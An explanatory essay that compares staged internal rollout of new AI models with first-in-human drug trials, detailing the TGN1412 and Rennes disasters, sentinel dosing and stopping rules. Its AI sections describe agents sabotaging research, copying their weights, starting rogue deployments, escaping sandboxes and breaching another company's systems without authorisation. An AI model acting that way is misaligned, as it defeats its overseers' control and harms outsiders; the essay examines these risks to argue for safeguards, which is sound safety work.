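# Staged internal rollout of new AI models, compared with first-in-human drug trials

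## Why a model's first use inside its own company is a safety question

In a staged internal rollout, an AI company starts using a new model for its own work by giving it to a small group of staff. Reviewers examine what happened before other staff get the model, and the company uses conditions it wrote beforehand to decide whether to widen or stop its use. The closest precedent is the first-in-human trial, which gives a new drug to people for the first time, usually a few dozen healthy volunteers. Regulators introduced many of the safeguards in those trials after a 2006 trial of the antibody TGN1412 went badly wrong.

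AI companies already use new models in-house before anyone outside sees them. A company's use of its own new model, before or without public release, is usually called internal deployment. The users may be staff or automated agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by running programs and acting on the results with little supervision.

Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as internally deployed when only the organisation that developed it can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this excludes publicly sold models that also generate training data or maintain the company's infrastructure, and defines the term by the task a model performs. The narrower definition works better here because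 staging concerns a new model's first use, though the wider one suits a debate about disclosure.

The internal period can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) dates the internal availability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Other models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate inside both companies about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would make the first internal use their only launch.

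The work these models do in-house has grown quickly. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was using Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, heavily in-house for coding, data generation and other agentic work. By August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in September, up from under 1% in February.

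To do this kind of work, a model needs access to company systems, such as a computing cluster for training other models or the source code it reviews. Stix and colleagues divide a model's possible permissions into reading (source code, research results, details of the security systems), writing (new code and tools) and executing (running experiments, or committing code to the company's repository without a human's approval). Some of these permissions are now ordinary. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that its developers routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

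### How harm can come before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that a powerful model can put outsiders at risk as soon as a company possesses or uses it. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would give them the model itself. Employees may misuse it while the public does not know it exists. An agent may also pursue a goal that nobody gave it, and sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's computers or talk people into helping it. A safety test before sale is enough for most products, because the person at risk is the buyer, but a test just before an AI model's public release comes too late for these risks. METR therefore asked companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread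 internal use.

Staging is most promising against the danger that an agent misbehaves during ordinary work, because a period of closely watched use might reveal conduct that tests had missed. A small first group also means fewer insiders who could misuse the model, but only until access widens. Staging does almost nothing to prevent theft, because the weights exist from the end of training, however few people use the model. METR noted that a company can stop using a model and still have to guard its weights.

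Models used inside a company may also have weaker safeguards than those released to the public. Company researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request because they haven't been trained to refuse harmful ones. Stix and colleagues expected commercial pressure to weaken internal safeguards too, since safeguards often reduce capability and an in-house tool has no customers to reassure. Their view was speculative because little information was public. Delaney and colleagues have since provided some confirmation, pointing out that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology.

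The harms Delaney and colleagues list are sabotage of the company's own AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, and the escape or theft of the model's weights. Sabotage is a particular problem for proposals to require a waiting period, because a model that writes training data, or the tests its successor must pass, could plant flaws in that successor that compound over time and are hard to detect. A week of observation might not reveal them.

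In early 2025 this concern rested mostly on argument, but 2026 brought firmer evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. In July, OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without authorisation. Mills attributes the breach to unreleased models. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, put the number of agents at about a thousand. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects a lawsuit over the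 breach as meritless but accepts that the incident was serious. The breach shows that a model can hurt outsiders before its release, and an Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." One breach is not enough to estimate how often such harm occurs.

Outsiders are badly placed to notice such trouble early. A public launch brings independent testers, journalists and complaining customers, and companies often respond to what they find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that internal deployment produces no such signals. It therefore matters a good deal whether a company evaluates a model before or after its staff start using it widely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, criticised OpenAI on this point in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026),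 urging it to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

### How a new drug first reaches people

Drug developers have long faced a version of this problem, because laboratory tests cannot fully show how a new drug will affect people. They test the compound on cells and animals, look for the doses that cause harm, and work out a low starting dose for people. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) lists some reasons animal results can mislead: a drug may bind more strongly to its target in humans than in the test species, the target may sit in different tissues, or human cells may respond differently once the drug has bound. The more specific a drug is to human biology, the less developers can learn about it from animal studies. A first-in-human trial tests how well people tolerate the drug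 and how far the animal results hold for them.

The trial gives the drug to small groups of people called cohorts, whose members all get the same dose. In the common design, each member of the first cohort takes a single low dose. If the results are acceptable, a second cohort takes a higher dose, and so on. This is called dose escalation. Later cohorts may take repeated doses. Before each increase, a review group examines the data from every cohort so far, and the agency wants the group's conclusions in writing before the trial moves on. The agency also asks drug companies to consider including experts from outside the study, who have less reason to want the trial to continue.

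Within a cohort, investigators stagger the doses, leaving a set interval between one exposure and the next. The person who goes first is the sentinel. A sentinel can also be a small group, and in a trial that compares the drug with a placebo, one volunteer takes each. Investigators do this so that a drug with a terrible effect harms one person instead of eight.

After the sentinel receives a dose, nobody else receives the drug during an observation period, while the investigators watch for reactions and review the data. The agency sets no standard length for this period, but a drug that stays in the body for a long time, or one about which little is known, calls for a longer wait. Even a well-chosen wait can miss something. In the agency's example, a trial requires 48 hours of safety data before the next dose level, but a significant event appears on the seventh day. Reviewers must therefore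 keep reviewing the earlier cohorts after the trial has moved on.

A stopping rule is a condition, written down in advance, that halts further exposure when it is met. For trials in healthy volunteers, the agency expects at least two such rules. Dosing must stop after one serious reaction with a possible link to the drug, or after two severe but less dangerous reactions in the same cohort. A reaction is "serious" if it involves death, danger to life, disability or a hospital stay. Each rule must also specify whether the halt is temporary or final. Writing the rules beforehand takes the decision away from people who, during the trial, have money and months of work at stake. The agency also lets investigators lengthen a review between dose levels when new data worry them, if the plan provides for it, but requires a formal amendment to shorten one.

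### The proposal, and how it differs from staged public release

In the AI version of the proposal, a company trains and tests a model, then gives it to a small group of staff with narrow permissions and records everything the model does. Nobody else uses the model for a fixed period. People who did not build it then check the records against rules written before the first use. These rules list the findings that halt the rollout, such as an attempt by the model to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment it is supposed to stay in. If nothing has triggered a rule, the company admits more staff or grants wider permissions, and repeats the process.

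*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited, monitored internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited use. It credits the limited rollout with revealing the failures. That is plausible, but the company did not say how many staff had access and had no wider rollout to compare with. A rollout to a thousand users might have exposed the same failures faster, but with more damage.

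Stix and colleagues warn that restricting a model to selected teams can weaken accountability, because fewer people know what it can do or what it is doing. They also warn that restricting it to a company's leadership concentrates power with hardly any oversight. A sentinel group needs reviewers from outside it for these reasons as well as the medical one.

Drug trials and internal AI rollouts also differ in who gets hurt. METR named clinical trials of medical devices among the tests that suit ordinary products, where the main risk falls on the user. A drug volunteer bears the harm and can report a headache, while the engineer who first runs a new model may feel no effect when it damages a codebase or another company's servers. "Exposure" to a new model therefore has to include the systems it can reach as well as the people who use it.

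Staged internal rollout is easy to confuse with staged release, a term OpenAI made familiar in 2019. That February, the company announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones over nine months. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says staged release was meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each stage. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

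In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public in stages, with a larger version of the model at each stage. In an internal rollout, the model stays the same while its permissions and number of users grow. The GPT-2 stages guarded against misuse by outsiders, but they could not be reversed, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. A company can withdraw internal access in minutes, although it cannot undo what the model has already done. The GPT-2 stages also put no limit on OpenAI's own staff, who had the full model before the first stage began.

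Companies now also use "staged release" to mean opening a model to selected customers before the rest. Stix and colleagues noted in April 2025 that this was common for outside users, but that they could not tell from public information whether companies did anything similar for their own employees. Anthropic has since supplied one example by testing Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use.

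A day is a short wait by the standards of medicine, and an AI company has reasons to keep it short. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, a figure that Charnock and colleagues cite, so the company loses a great deal of work, including safety work, each day that most of its staff cannot use such a model. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whether staging reveals harm while it can still reach only a few people, and on how much the company gives up by staging. The record of drug trials, software releases and AI companies' own attempts can help to answer both questions.

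## The TGN1412 trial of 2006 and the first European guideline

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing for leukaemia and for autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received it within about an hour of one another, and all six needed intensive care. Waiting a day after the first dose would have kept the drug from the other five men, so the trial is the standard example in arguments for staggering first exposures. Staggering would not have protected the first man, however long the wait.

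T cells are white blood cells that attack infected cells and direct other parts of the immune system. They normally activate only after two signals, one through a receptor that recognises a particular target and a supporting one through a protein called CD28. Needing both signals helps keep them from attacking the body by mistake. TGN1412 was a "superagonist", an antibody that stimulates CD28 so strongly that T cells barely need the other signal. In rodents, the antibody mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest. TeGenero expected it to do the same in people, which would make it suitable for treating a disease in which the immune system is overactive.

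TeGenero hired Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, to conduct the study in a unit Parexel leased at the hospital. According to slides by the FDA, the American drug regulator, the plan was to test single doses of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in four successive cohorts of eight volunteers. In each cohort, six people would receive the drug and two a placebo. Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), approved the trial in January 2006, and a local ethics committee approved it in February.

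According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), an immunologist writing on TeGenero's headed paper told the ethics committee that the drug might cause cytokine release syndrome, a flood of the signalling proteins (cytokines) that immune cells use to set off inflammation. The immunologist judged the risk to be low but could not exclude it. Neither the MHRA's medical assessor nor the committee questioned the plan to dose all eight volunteers within two hours, and the assessor didn't ask how long the immune test results would take to arrive. The volunteers' information sheet said that doses would be staggered "for practical reasons". The gap let staff finish one infusion before starting the next, but nobody had planned it as an observation period.

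### The day of the trial

The most detailed account is *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), by the hospital doctors who took over the men's care. The first infusion began at 08:00 and the rest followed at ten-minute intervals. Each infusion lasted three to six minutes. The volunteers on placebo were second and last, and the sixth man on the drug received his dose at 09:00.

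Five of the six men developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, and all six developed lower back pain after 57 to 95 minutes. They became restless, with varying degrees of nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea, and four had violent shivering. Their blood pressure fell between three and a half and about four and a half hours after infusion, and fevers of 39.5 to 40°C followed. At five hours, one man showed signs of respiratory failure. Staff gave the first steroids, which reduce inflammation, about five and a half hours after infusion.

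The men then seemed to improve, but twelve hours after his infusion one of them was in such distress that doctors put him on a ventilator and moved him to the hospital's intensive care unit. They moved the other five there at about 16 hours, fearing the same rapid decline. All six had fluid or inflammation in both lungs, failing kidneys and a disorder in which blood clots form throughout the circulation, and all needed a form of dialysis.

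The men's blood had begun to change much earlier than this. Within an hour of infusion, the typical level of tumour necrosis factor alpha, an inflammatory cytokine, had risen from about 3 picograms per millilitre to 1,760. According to the Royal Statistical Society, staff at the trial unit probably could not see those figures on the day. Blood samples also went to an outside laboratory eight hours after infusion, as the protocol required, but the results came too late to guide treatment.

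All six men survived, after spending 4 to 21 days in intensive care. The sickest man had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. Over the following month, the men had peeling skin and weak muscles, and five had trouble concentrating and finding words. *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2024), a statement for the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, reports that two years later all six had memory difficulties, three had been diagnosed with mild to moderate depression, and one had lost parts of his fingers to amputation.

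### How many people a longer interval would have spared

Staff took 60 minutes to start the drug in all six men, and the earliest symptom, a headache, took 50 minutes to appear. Even if the first man had been the quickest to react, his headache would have begun as the fifth man's infusion was starting. Staff would then have had ten minutes to recognise it as a danger sign and prevent the sixth man's exposure.

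The table below shows how many people would have received the drug if staff had left longer intervals between doses. It keeps the real order of the volunteers, including the two on placebo, and assumes that the first man's symptoms appeared within the range doctors recorded for the group. Each of the last three columns gives the count, including the first man, if staff had stopped dosing when that column's sign appeared.

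| Interval between volunteers | Sixth drug dose due | Stop at first pain (08:50–09:35) | Stop at fall in blood pressure (11:30–12:40) | Stop at critical illness (20:00–midnight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes (actual) | 09:00, same day | 5 or 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two hours | 20:00, same day | 1 | 1 or 2 | 6 |
| One day | 08:00, six days later | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a cohort with no placebo, the number of people exposed by the time a warning sign appears is *t*/*d*, rounded down, plus one, where *t* is the time the sign takes to appear and *d* is the interval between doses. This number is capped at the size of the cohort. If the sign takes four hours to appear and doses are two hours apart, three people are exposed. The table shows only one or two at that point because the second volunteer happened to be on placebo.

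A two-hour interval would have been enough only if staff had been willing to stop the trial over a headache and a sore back. If they had waited for an unmistakable sign, such as organ failure, everyone would have received the drug. A one-day interval would have required much less judgement, because the first man would have been critically ill by the following morning. The interval must therefore be long enough for a reaction to begin and become recognisable. It must also allow for laboratory delays, which is why the Royal Statistical Society wanted trial plans to state how long safety results would take. A cytokine test that gave results in two hours could have justified a much shorter wait than a day.

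The two published records give each man's dose and the time of his transfer to intensive care, so readers can match the patients to the order of dosing. The first man to receive the drug spent seven days in intensive care. The two who became most seriously ill, and spent 11 and 21 days there, were third and fourth, and would have been spared if the trial had waited a day after the first dose.

Staggered dosing reduces the number of people harmed, but not the risk to the sentinel, the first person dosed. Bonate and colleagues note that a sentinel in the TGN1412 trial would still have suffered a life-threatening reaction, while the later volunteers would have avoided severe pain and irreversible damage. The danger was also unusually easy to detect with a sentinel, because the reaction was fast and, at this dose, affected everyone who received the drug. Had it affected one person in ten, the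 first man would probably have been well the next morning and the trial would have continued.

The sentinel must also receive the actual drug. The TGN1412 plan assigned one saline placebo at random among the first four volunteers, so the first person had a one-in-four chance of getting it. Staff in a blinded trial do not know who has received what, so they could have waited a full day, seen a healthy volunteer and dosed the rest with false confidence.

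### Why the monkeys did not react

Before the trial, TeGenero tested the antibody on cynomolgus monkeys. Some received 500 times the dose later given to the volunteers, and none had a cytokine storm (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, 2006). TeGenero set its starting dose by taking the amount that had not harmed the monkeys and reducing it by a safety margin.

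The margin failed because effector memory T cells, which did the damage, carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, nobody knew about this difference in 2006. These cells are left over from earlier infections and respond quickly when stimulated again. TGN1412 activated them strongly in humans, but the monkeys' cells lacked its target, so even a larger dose could not have exposed the problem. The review *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that scientists needed six years to work out the full explanation.

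Simple tests on human blood would not have revealed the danger either. After the disaster, scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control added TGN1412 to blood samples and found no surge of cytokines, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reported. Stebbings and colleagues then fixed the antibody in place instead of leaving it loose in the liquid, as they described in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007). Human white blood cells exposed to the fixed antibody released large amounts of cytokines and multiplied rapidly.

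One likely reason is that an antibody has two working ends. One end binds the target, in this case CD28, and the other, the Fc region, can attach to receptors on other cells. The review *Living in LALA land* explains that T cell activation by TGN1412 needed both ends, and that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the Fc region. Fixing the antibody in place may imitate how other cells hold it in the body. The test would have predicted the reaction if anyone had run it before March 2006, but scientists devised it after the trial, when they already knew what reaction they were trying to reproduce.

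The primate studies may have contained a faint sign of the danger. *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster* notes a low-level release of cytokines in the monkeys and argues that it should have prompted more caution. The doctors who treated the volunteers wrote that the preclinical studies had shown nothing like the release they saw in the men. Both can be true. A small rise in monkeys is weak evidence of a catastrophe in people, but it was still a reason to treat the first human dose as more uncertain than the 500-fold margin implied.

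### The Duff report and the dispute over blame

The MHRA suspended the trial the next day and soon reported that it had found no fault in the drug's manufacture or in how staff gave it. Parexel had followed the approved plan. In April, ministers appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Professor Gordon Duff, who chaired Britain's Commission on Human Medicines, to decide how such trials should change. While the group worked, the MHRA began to require outside expert advice on first trials of any similar antibody, or of any drug that acted on the immune system in a new way. Companies agreed to suspend six such trials that had not yet started.

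The Duff report, published in December 2006, made 22 recommendations. It advised investigators to dose volunteers one after another, "with an appropriate period of observation between dosing", as quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology. It also recommended erring on the side of caution when setting starting doses for high-risk drugs, and thinking more about how fast to give each dose. It asked companies to justify using healthy volunteers, regulators to seek independent advice, and both to share safety findings from unpublished studies. In the Science Media Centre's *scientists comment on the Expert Scientific Group report on Northwick Park drug trials*, the cancer specialist Karol Sikora called this staggering of doses the most important recommendation.

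Others thought the main failure was giving anyone that dose at all. The MHRA maintained that the effects were unexpected. Duff's group said that the animal studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", although they had met the regulations then in force. Lawyers for the volunteers complained of a whitewash. David Glover, a former chief medical officer of an antibody company, told the Science Media Centre that the laboratory results in the report proved the effects were predictable. Bonate and colleagues say that most experts now regard the event as a probable overdose, because the first dose nearly saturated the CD28 receptors that the drug was meant to stimulate.

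The evidence supports the critics on the dose and the MHRA on the animal tests. At the time, nobody had the laboratory method that later reproduced the storm or knew that the monkey cells lacked CD28. But TeGenero's own adviser had named the reaction as a possibility, and a dose that occupies almost every receptor is hard to defend as a cautious start for a new kind of immune stimulant. The Royal Statistical Society made the more basic criticism that most human T cells carry CD28, so there was no obvious reason for the drug to act mainly on regulatory ones. It said the failure to find out why the drug did so in rodents "may be the root cause" of what happened.

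The ten-minute interval was short even by the standards of the time. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that cautious administration was already a requirement before 2006, and that a textbook published in 2005 had covered the need for long enough intervals. Common practice may well have been laxer than the textbooks, since neither the MHRA's assessor nor the ethics committee objected. Public reassurances about the safety of first trials were based mainly on experience with ordinary chemical drugs, and the MHRA had approved only 40 first trials of this type of antibody since May 2004.

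The case for staggering doses depends little on who was to blame. If the reaction was unpredictable, a wait after the first volunteer was the only protection left for the others. If it was predictable, the wait would have limited the damage from TeGenero's error and the regulator's failure to catch it. Staggering does not replace choosing a safer dose in either case, and Bonate and colleagues worry that ethics committees now take false comfort from a sentinel when they should be examining the laboratory evidence.

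### What the 2007 guideline required

European regulators turned much of Duff's advice into EU-wide guidance. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on Requirements for First-in-Man Clinical Trials* (2007) appeared a year after the trial, and FDAnews' *First-in-Human Trials Guideline Focuses on Lowering, Managing Risks* (2007) dates the final version to July. The draft treated a drug as potentially high-risk if there were concerns about how it worked, what it acted on or how relevant animal tests were to people. It listed drugs that strongly stimulate CD28 as an example.

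In the draft, the agency told companies to dose the volunteers in each cohort one at a time, with an adequate observation period between the first, second and later volunteers, and to justify any exception. It did not specify how many hours to wait, so each company had to choose the interval and defend it. In the final guideline, the agency asked that one volunteer in each cohort receive the active drug before the rest, which removes the risk that the sentinel, the volunteer dosed first, receives a placebo. Bonate and colleagues report that in practice the wait is typically at least a day.

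The draft required a review of all the results between cohorts, and an unexpected response might mean changing the planned dose increases. It also required stopping rules for individual volunteers, for each cohort and for the whole trial. It let the company decide the content of these rules, whereas the 2017 revision specifies reactions that must halt dosing. The company had to state in its plan who would decide on further doses and how, and explain any choice not to use an independent safety board.

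Some of the requirements protect the sentinel as well. For intravenous drugs, the draft suggested an infusion over several hours instead of several minutes, so that staff could stop partway. The TGN1412 infusions were over long before the first headache. If staff had spread the same dose evenly over four hours, and symptoms had still begun after one hour, the first man would have received only a quarter of the dose by then. The reaction might have started later at the slower rate, so the benefit is uncertain. The draft also called for a treatment plan for any severe reaction the company could foresee, intensive care nearby, and a lower starting dose based on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people.

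The guideline did not have the force of law. According to a European Medicines Agency notice about a workshop on the draft, companies could depart from such guidelines if they could justify doing so. Before 2006 a reviewer had to think to ask about the interval, but under the guideline the company had to raise the subject and give its reasons.

### The drug's return

TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006, saying that the trial had made it impossible to attract investment, and an anonymous buyer acquired the company. The antibody was later tested again in healthy volunteers in Russia as TAB08. Investigators started at about a thousandth of the London dose and increased it in steps, staying far below the London level. The volunteers showed signs of the regulatory response that TeGenero had wanted, without a cytokine storm. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic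 for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* later argued for testing the antibody against a childhood cancer.

The Russian results are further evidence that the London dose was too high. An observation period would have protected five of the six men in London, and a starting dose as low as the Russian one would probably have protected all six.

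## The Rennes trial of 2016 and the revised guideline

In January 2016, a man died in a first-in-human trial in Rennes, in western France, and other volunteers suffered brain damage. The drug was BIA 10-2474, a capsule that the Portuguese company Bial was developing mainly for nerve pain. The volunteers fell ill only after five or six daily doses, whereas TGN1412 had made the London volunteers ill within two hours. Waiting a day after the first volunteer's dose would have spared five of the six men in London, but it would probably have revealed nothing in Rennes. European regulators revised their guideline in 2017.

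BIA 10-2474 blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Drug companies had already developed more than ten other FAAH inhibitors. None had reached the market, many because they worked poorly, but none had caused this kind of brain damage, according to the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which independent experts wrote for ANSM, the French medicines agency.

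That record helps explain why the trial had so few precautions. The 2007 European guideline pressed companies to dose volunteers one at a time, but only if the drug looked high-risk. Bial judged that its drug did not, and ANSM agreed when it approved the trial in June 2015. Two government inspectors found that the agency's assessor had filled in an outdated report form (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016, *Enquete sur des incidents graves*). The current form drew attention to the intervals between volunteers and between cohorts, so the agency would have had to take an explicit position on them if the assessor had used it.

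### What the earlier volunteers tolerated

Bial hired Biotrial, a French company that runs drug trials, to conduct the study. It began in July 2015 with single doses, which rose from 0.25 mg in the first cohort to 100 mg in the eighth. Each cohort had eight volunteers, six on the drug and two on a placebo. Only the first cohort had sentinels, with one volunteer taking the drug and another a placebo 24 hours before the other six. In the other seven cohorts, all eight volunteers took their dose together. A separate group took 40 mg twice, once fasting and once after a fatty breakfast, to show whether food changed the drug's effects.

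The repeated-dose part started in October. Each volunteer was to take one dose a day for ten days, and all eight in a cohort started on the same day.

| Part of the trial | Dose | Doses per person | Total per person | People on the drug | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single doses, eight cohorts | 0.25 to 100 mg | 1 | Up to 100 mg | 48 | None |
| With and without food | 40 mg | 2, twenty days apart | 80 mg | 12 | None |
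| Repeated, cohort 1 | 2.5 mg a day | 10 | 25 mg | 6 | None |
| Repeated, cohort 2 | 5 mg a day | 10 | 50 mg | 6 | None |
| Repeated, cohort 3 | 10 mg a day | 10 | 100 mg | 6 | None |
| Repeated, cohort 4 | 20 mg a day | 10 | 200 mg | 6 | None |
| Repeated, cohort 5 | 50 mg a day | 5 or 6 | 250 or 300 mg | 6 | One death, four others ill |

By the end of December, 84 people had taken the drug without serious harm. Two volunteers on 10 mg a day had spells of blurred vision lasting ten to thirty minutes, which were the nearest thing to a warning. The investigators did not think the spells were relevant, and nobody on a higher dose reported any. After the accident, doctors examined and scanned the earlier volunteers and found no damage they could attribute to the drug.

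The step from 20 to 50 mg a day was the largest in the repeated-dose part, since each earlier step had doubled the dose. Bial and Biotrial raised the dose before they had the blood measurements from the 20 mg cohort, as the protocol allowed, and relied on those from the 10 mg cohort. At 10 mg, the drug built up over the course of treatment by a factor of about 1.7. If that factor held, a course of 50 mg doses would expose people to about as much as one dose of 85 mg (50 × 1.7), and six volunteers had already tolerated a single dose of 100 mg.

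The factor probably did not hold. The ANSM committee found that the body's means of clearing the drug seemed to become saturated somewhere between 40 and 100 mg. In the 50 mg cohort, the amount left in the blood before each new dose was still rising at the fifth and sixth doses. Bial's experts replied that the variation between volunteers was ordinary and that the 100 mg result was reassuring enough, and the inspectors did not feel able to settle the question. Even if Bial's experts were right, it is hard to see why the trial needed a 50 mg dose. The animal studies had suggested that it would take 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely in people, but in the volunteers 5 mg was almost enough. Going higher could add little to that effect and risked acting on something other than the enzyme.

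### The first admission and the next morning's dose

The 50 mg cohort started on Wednesday 6 January 2016. One volunteer fell ill on Sunday, the day of the fifth dose. Doctors saw him four times that day and sent him to Rennes University Hospital in the evening. The inspectors had no serious criticism of his care up to that point.

At eight o'clock on Monday morning, Biotrial's staff gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. Five of them were on the drug. By then the first man had been in hospital for more than ten hours and had got worse towards dawn, but nobody at Biotrial had asked the hospital how he was. Bial and Biotrial suspended the trial that afternoon. The first man was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began.

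The hospital admitted the other five volunteers on the drug over the following days. The inspectors and one chapter of the ANSM committee's report date these admissions to 13–15 January, while another chapter gives 11–13 January. Counting the man who died, five of the six had headaches, three had signs of damage to the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and three had reduced consciousness, ranging from drowsiness to coma. Two had memory problems. Scans of four volunteers showed abnormalities in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the pons, part of the brainstem. Two of the survivors got worse for three or four days before improving, and still had trouble with coordination and memory when they left hospital. Two others had milder symptoms and left without apparent lasting harm. The fifth survivor had no symptoms.

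The committee concluded that the drug had clearly caused the injuries, though it could not establish how. It thought the drug had most likely accumulated gradually in the brain and bound to proteins other than FAAH. Tests had shown that the drug was far less selective than its competitors. Bial had measured its effect on only a few other enzymes, whereas Pfizer had tested one of its own FAAH inhibitors against 68 receptors.

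The official accounts differ on whether Biotrial suspected the drug on Sunday night. The committee inferred from the Monday dosing that it did not. According to d'Autume and Duhamel, Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link when the man went to hospital. Their account deserves more weight, because they interviewed Biotrial's staff and examined its medical files, while the committee had no mandate to investigate conduct. It is also more damaging to Biotrial, because it means staff gave the sixth dose while they suspected the drug.

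The inspectors identified three major failings. Biotrial did not find out how the first man was before dosing the others. It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they still consented, as French law required. And neither company informed ANSM until Thursday 14 January, three days after they suspended the trial. AFP's *'Major shortcomings' in French drug trial death lab* (2016) reported Biotrial's reply to the preliminary findings, which was that the supposed failings were "in no way the cause" of the injuries. This is correct for the man who died, because he fell ill before any of the three occurred, but it is unproven for the other five, because each took one more dose than necessary.

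In May, the health minister accepted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations and said Biotrial would lose its authorisation to run early trials at the site unless it produced a plan within a month for preventing a recurrence (French Ministry for Social Affairs and Health, *Consequences of the serious accident which occurred in Rennes*, 2016). Biotrial disputed the final report and said it had already begun such a plan, according to CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine’s statement, disagrees with IGAS*.

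### Why a one-day wait would probably have missed the harm

If one volunteer had taken the first 50 mg dose a day before the others, he would almost certainly have been well after 24 hours. Six people had already taken a single dose twice as large without notable trouble, and nobody in the 50 mg cohort went to hospital before the fifth day. Reviewers would have had good reason to let the other volunteers start.

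A one-day wait would still have helped somewhat, because the sentinel would have stayed one dose ahead throughout the course. If the sentinel starts *L* days early and falls ill on the evening of his fifth day of dosing, each of the others has taken 5 − *L* doses. If staff also give the next morning's dose, as they did in Rennes, the number is 6 − *L*. The table assumes that the sentinel is the man who actually fell ill first.

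| Sentinel's head start | Taken by each of the others if dosing stops that evening | Taken if staff also give the next morning's dose |
|---|---|---|
| None (as in Rennes) | 5 doses, 250 mg | 6 doses, 300 mg |
| One day | 4 doses, 200 mg | 5 doses, 250 mg |
| Two days | 3 doses, 150 mg | 4 doses, 200 mg |
| Five days | None | 1 dose, 50 mg |
| Ten days (a full course) | None | None |

If the first man had started one day before the other five, and the response to his illness had been just as slow, each of the five would have taken 250 mg, the amount that killed him. Only a head start of about five days would have kept them nearly clear of the drug. A full ten-day head start at each of the six planned dose levels would have added about two months to the trial.

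Even a long wait after the first person is dosed can fail to reveal harm, depending on who that person is. One of the six people on the drug never developed symptoms, and the others reached hospital days after the first man. A sentinel who reacted late or not at all would have falsely reassured reviewers, just as a short wait would have.

The harm in Rennes depended on accumulated exposure rather than on first contact with the drug, as it had in London, so the relevant interval was the time the drug took to build up in the body. Staged internal rollout of an AI model also needs an interval that suits the risk. A day of observation can show what a model does in its first day of work. To catch misbehaviour that emerges only over long projects, or after the model has gained access to many systems, the first group must use the model for longer before everyone else does.

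### What a clear stopping rule could have done

The Rennes protocol required Bial and Biotrial to suspend the move to the next dose if at least four people in a cohort had severe adverse events of the same kind that the companies linked to the drug. For abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or heart traces, the threshold was six people. Only six of the eight volunteers in each cohort received the drug, so the first threshold was two-thirds of those taking it and the second was all of them.

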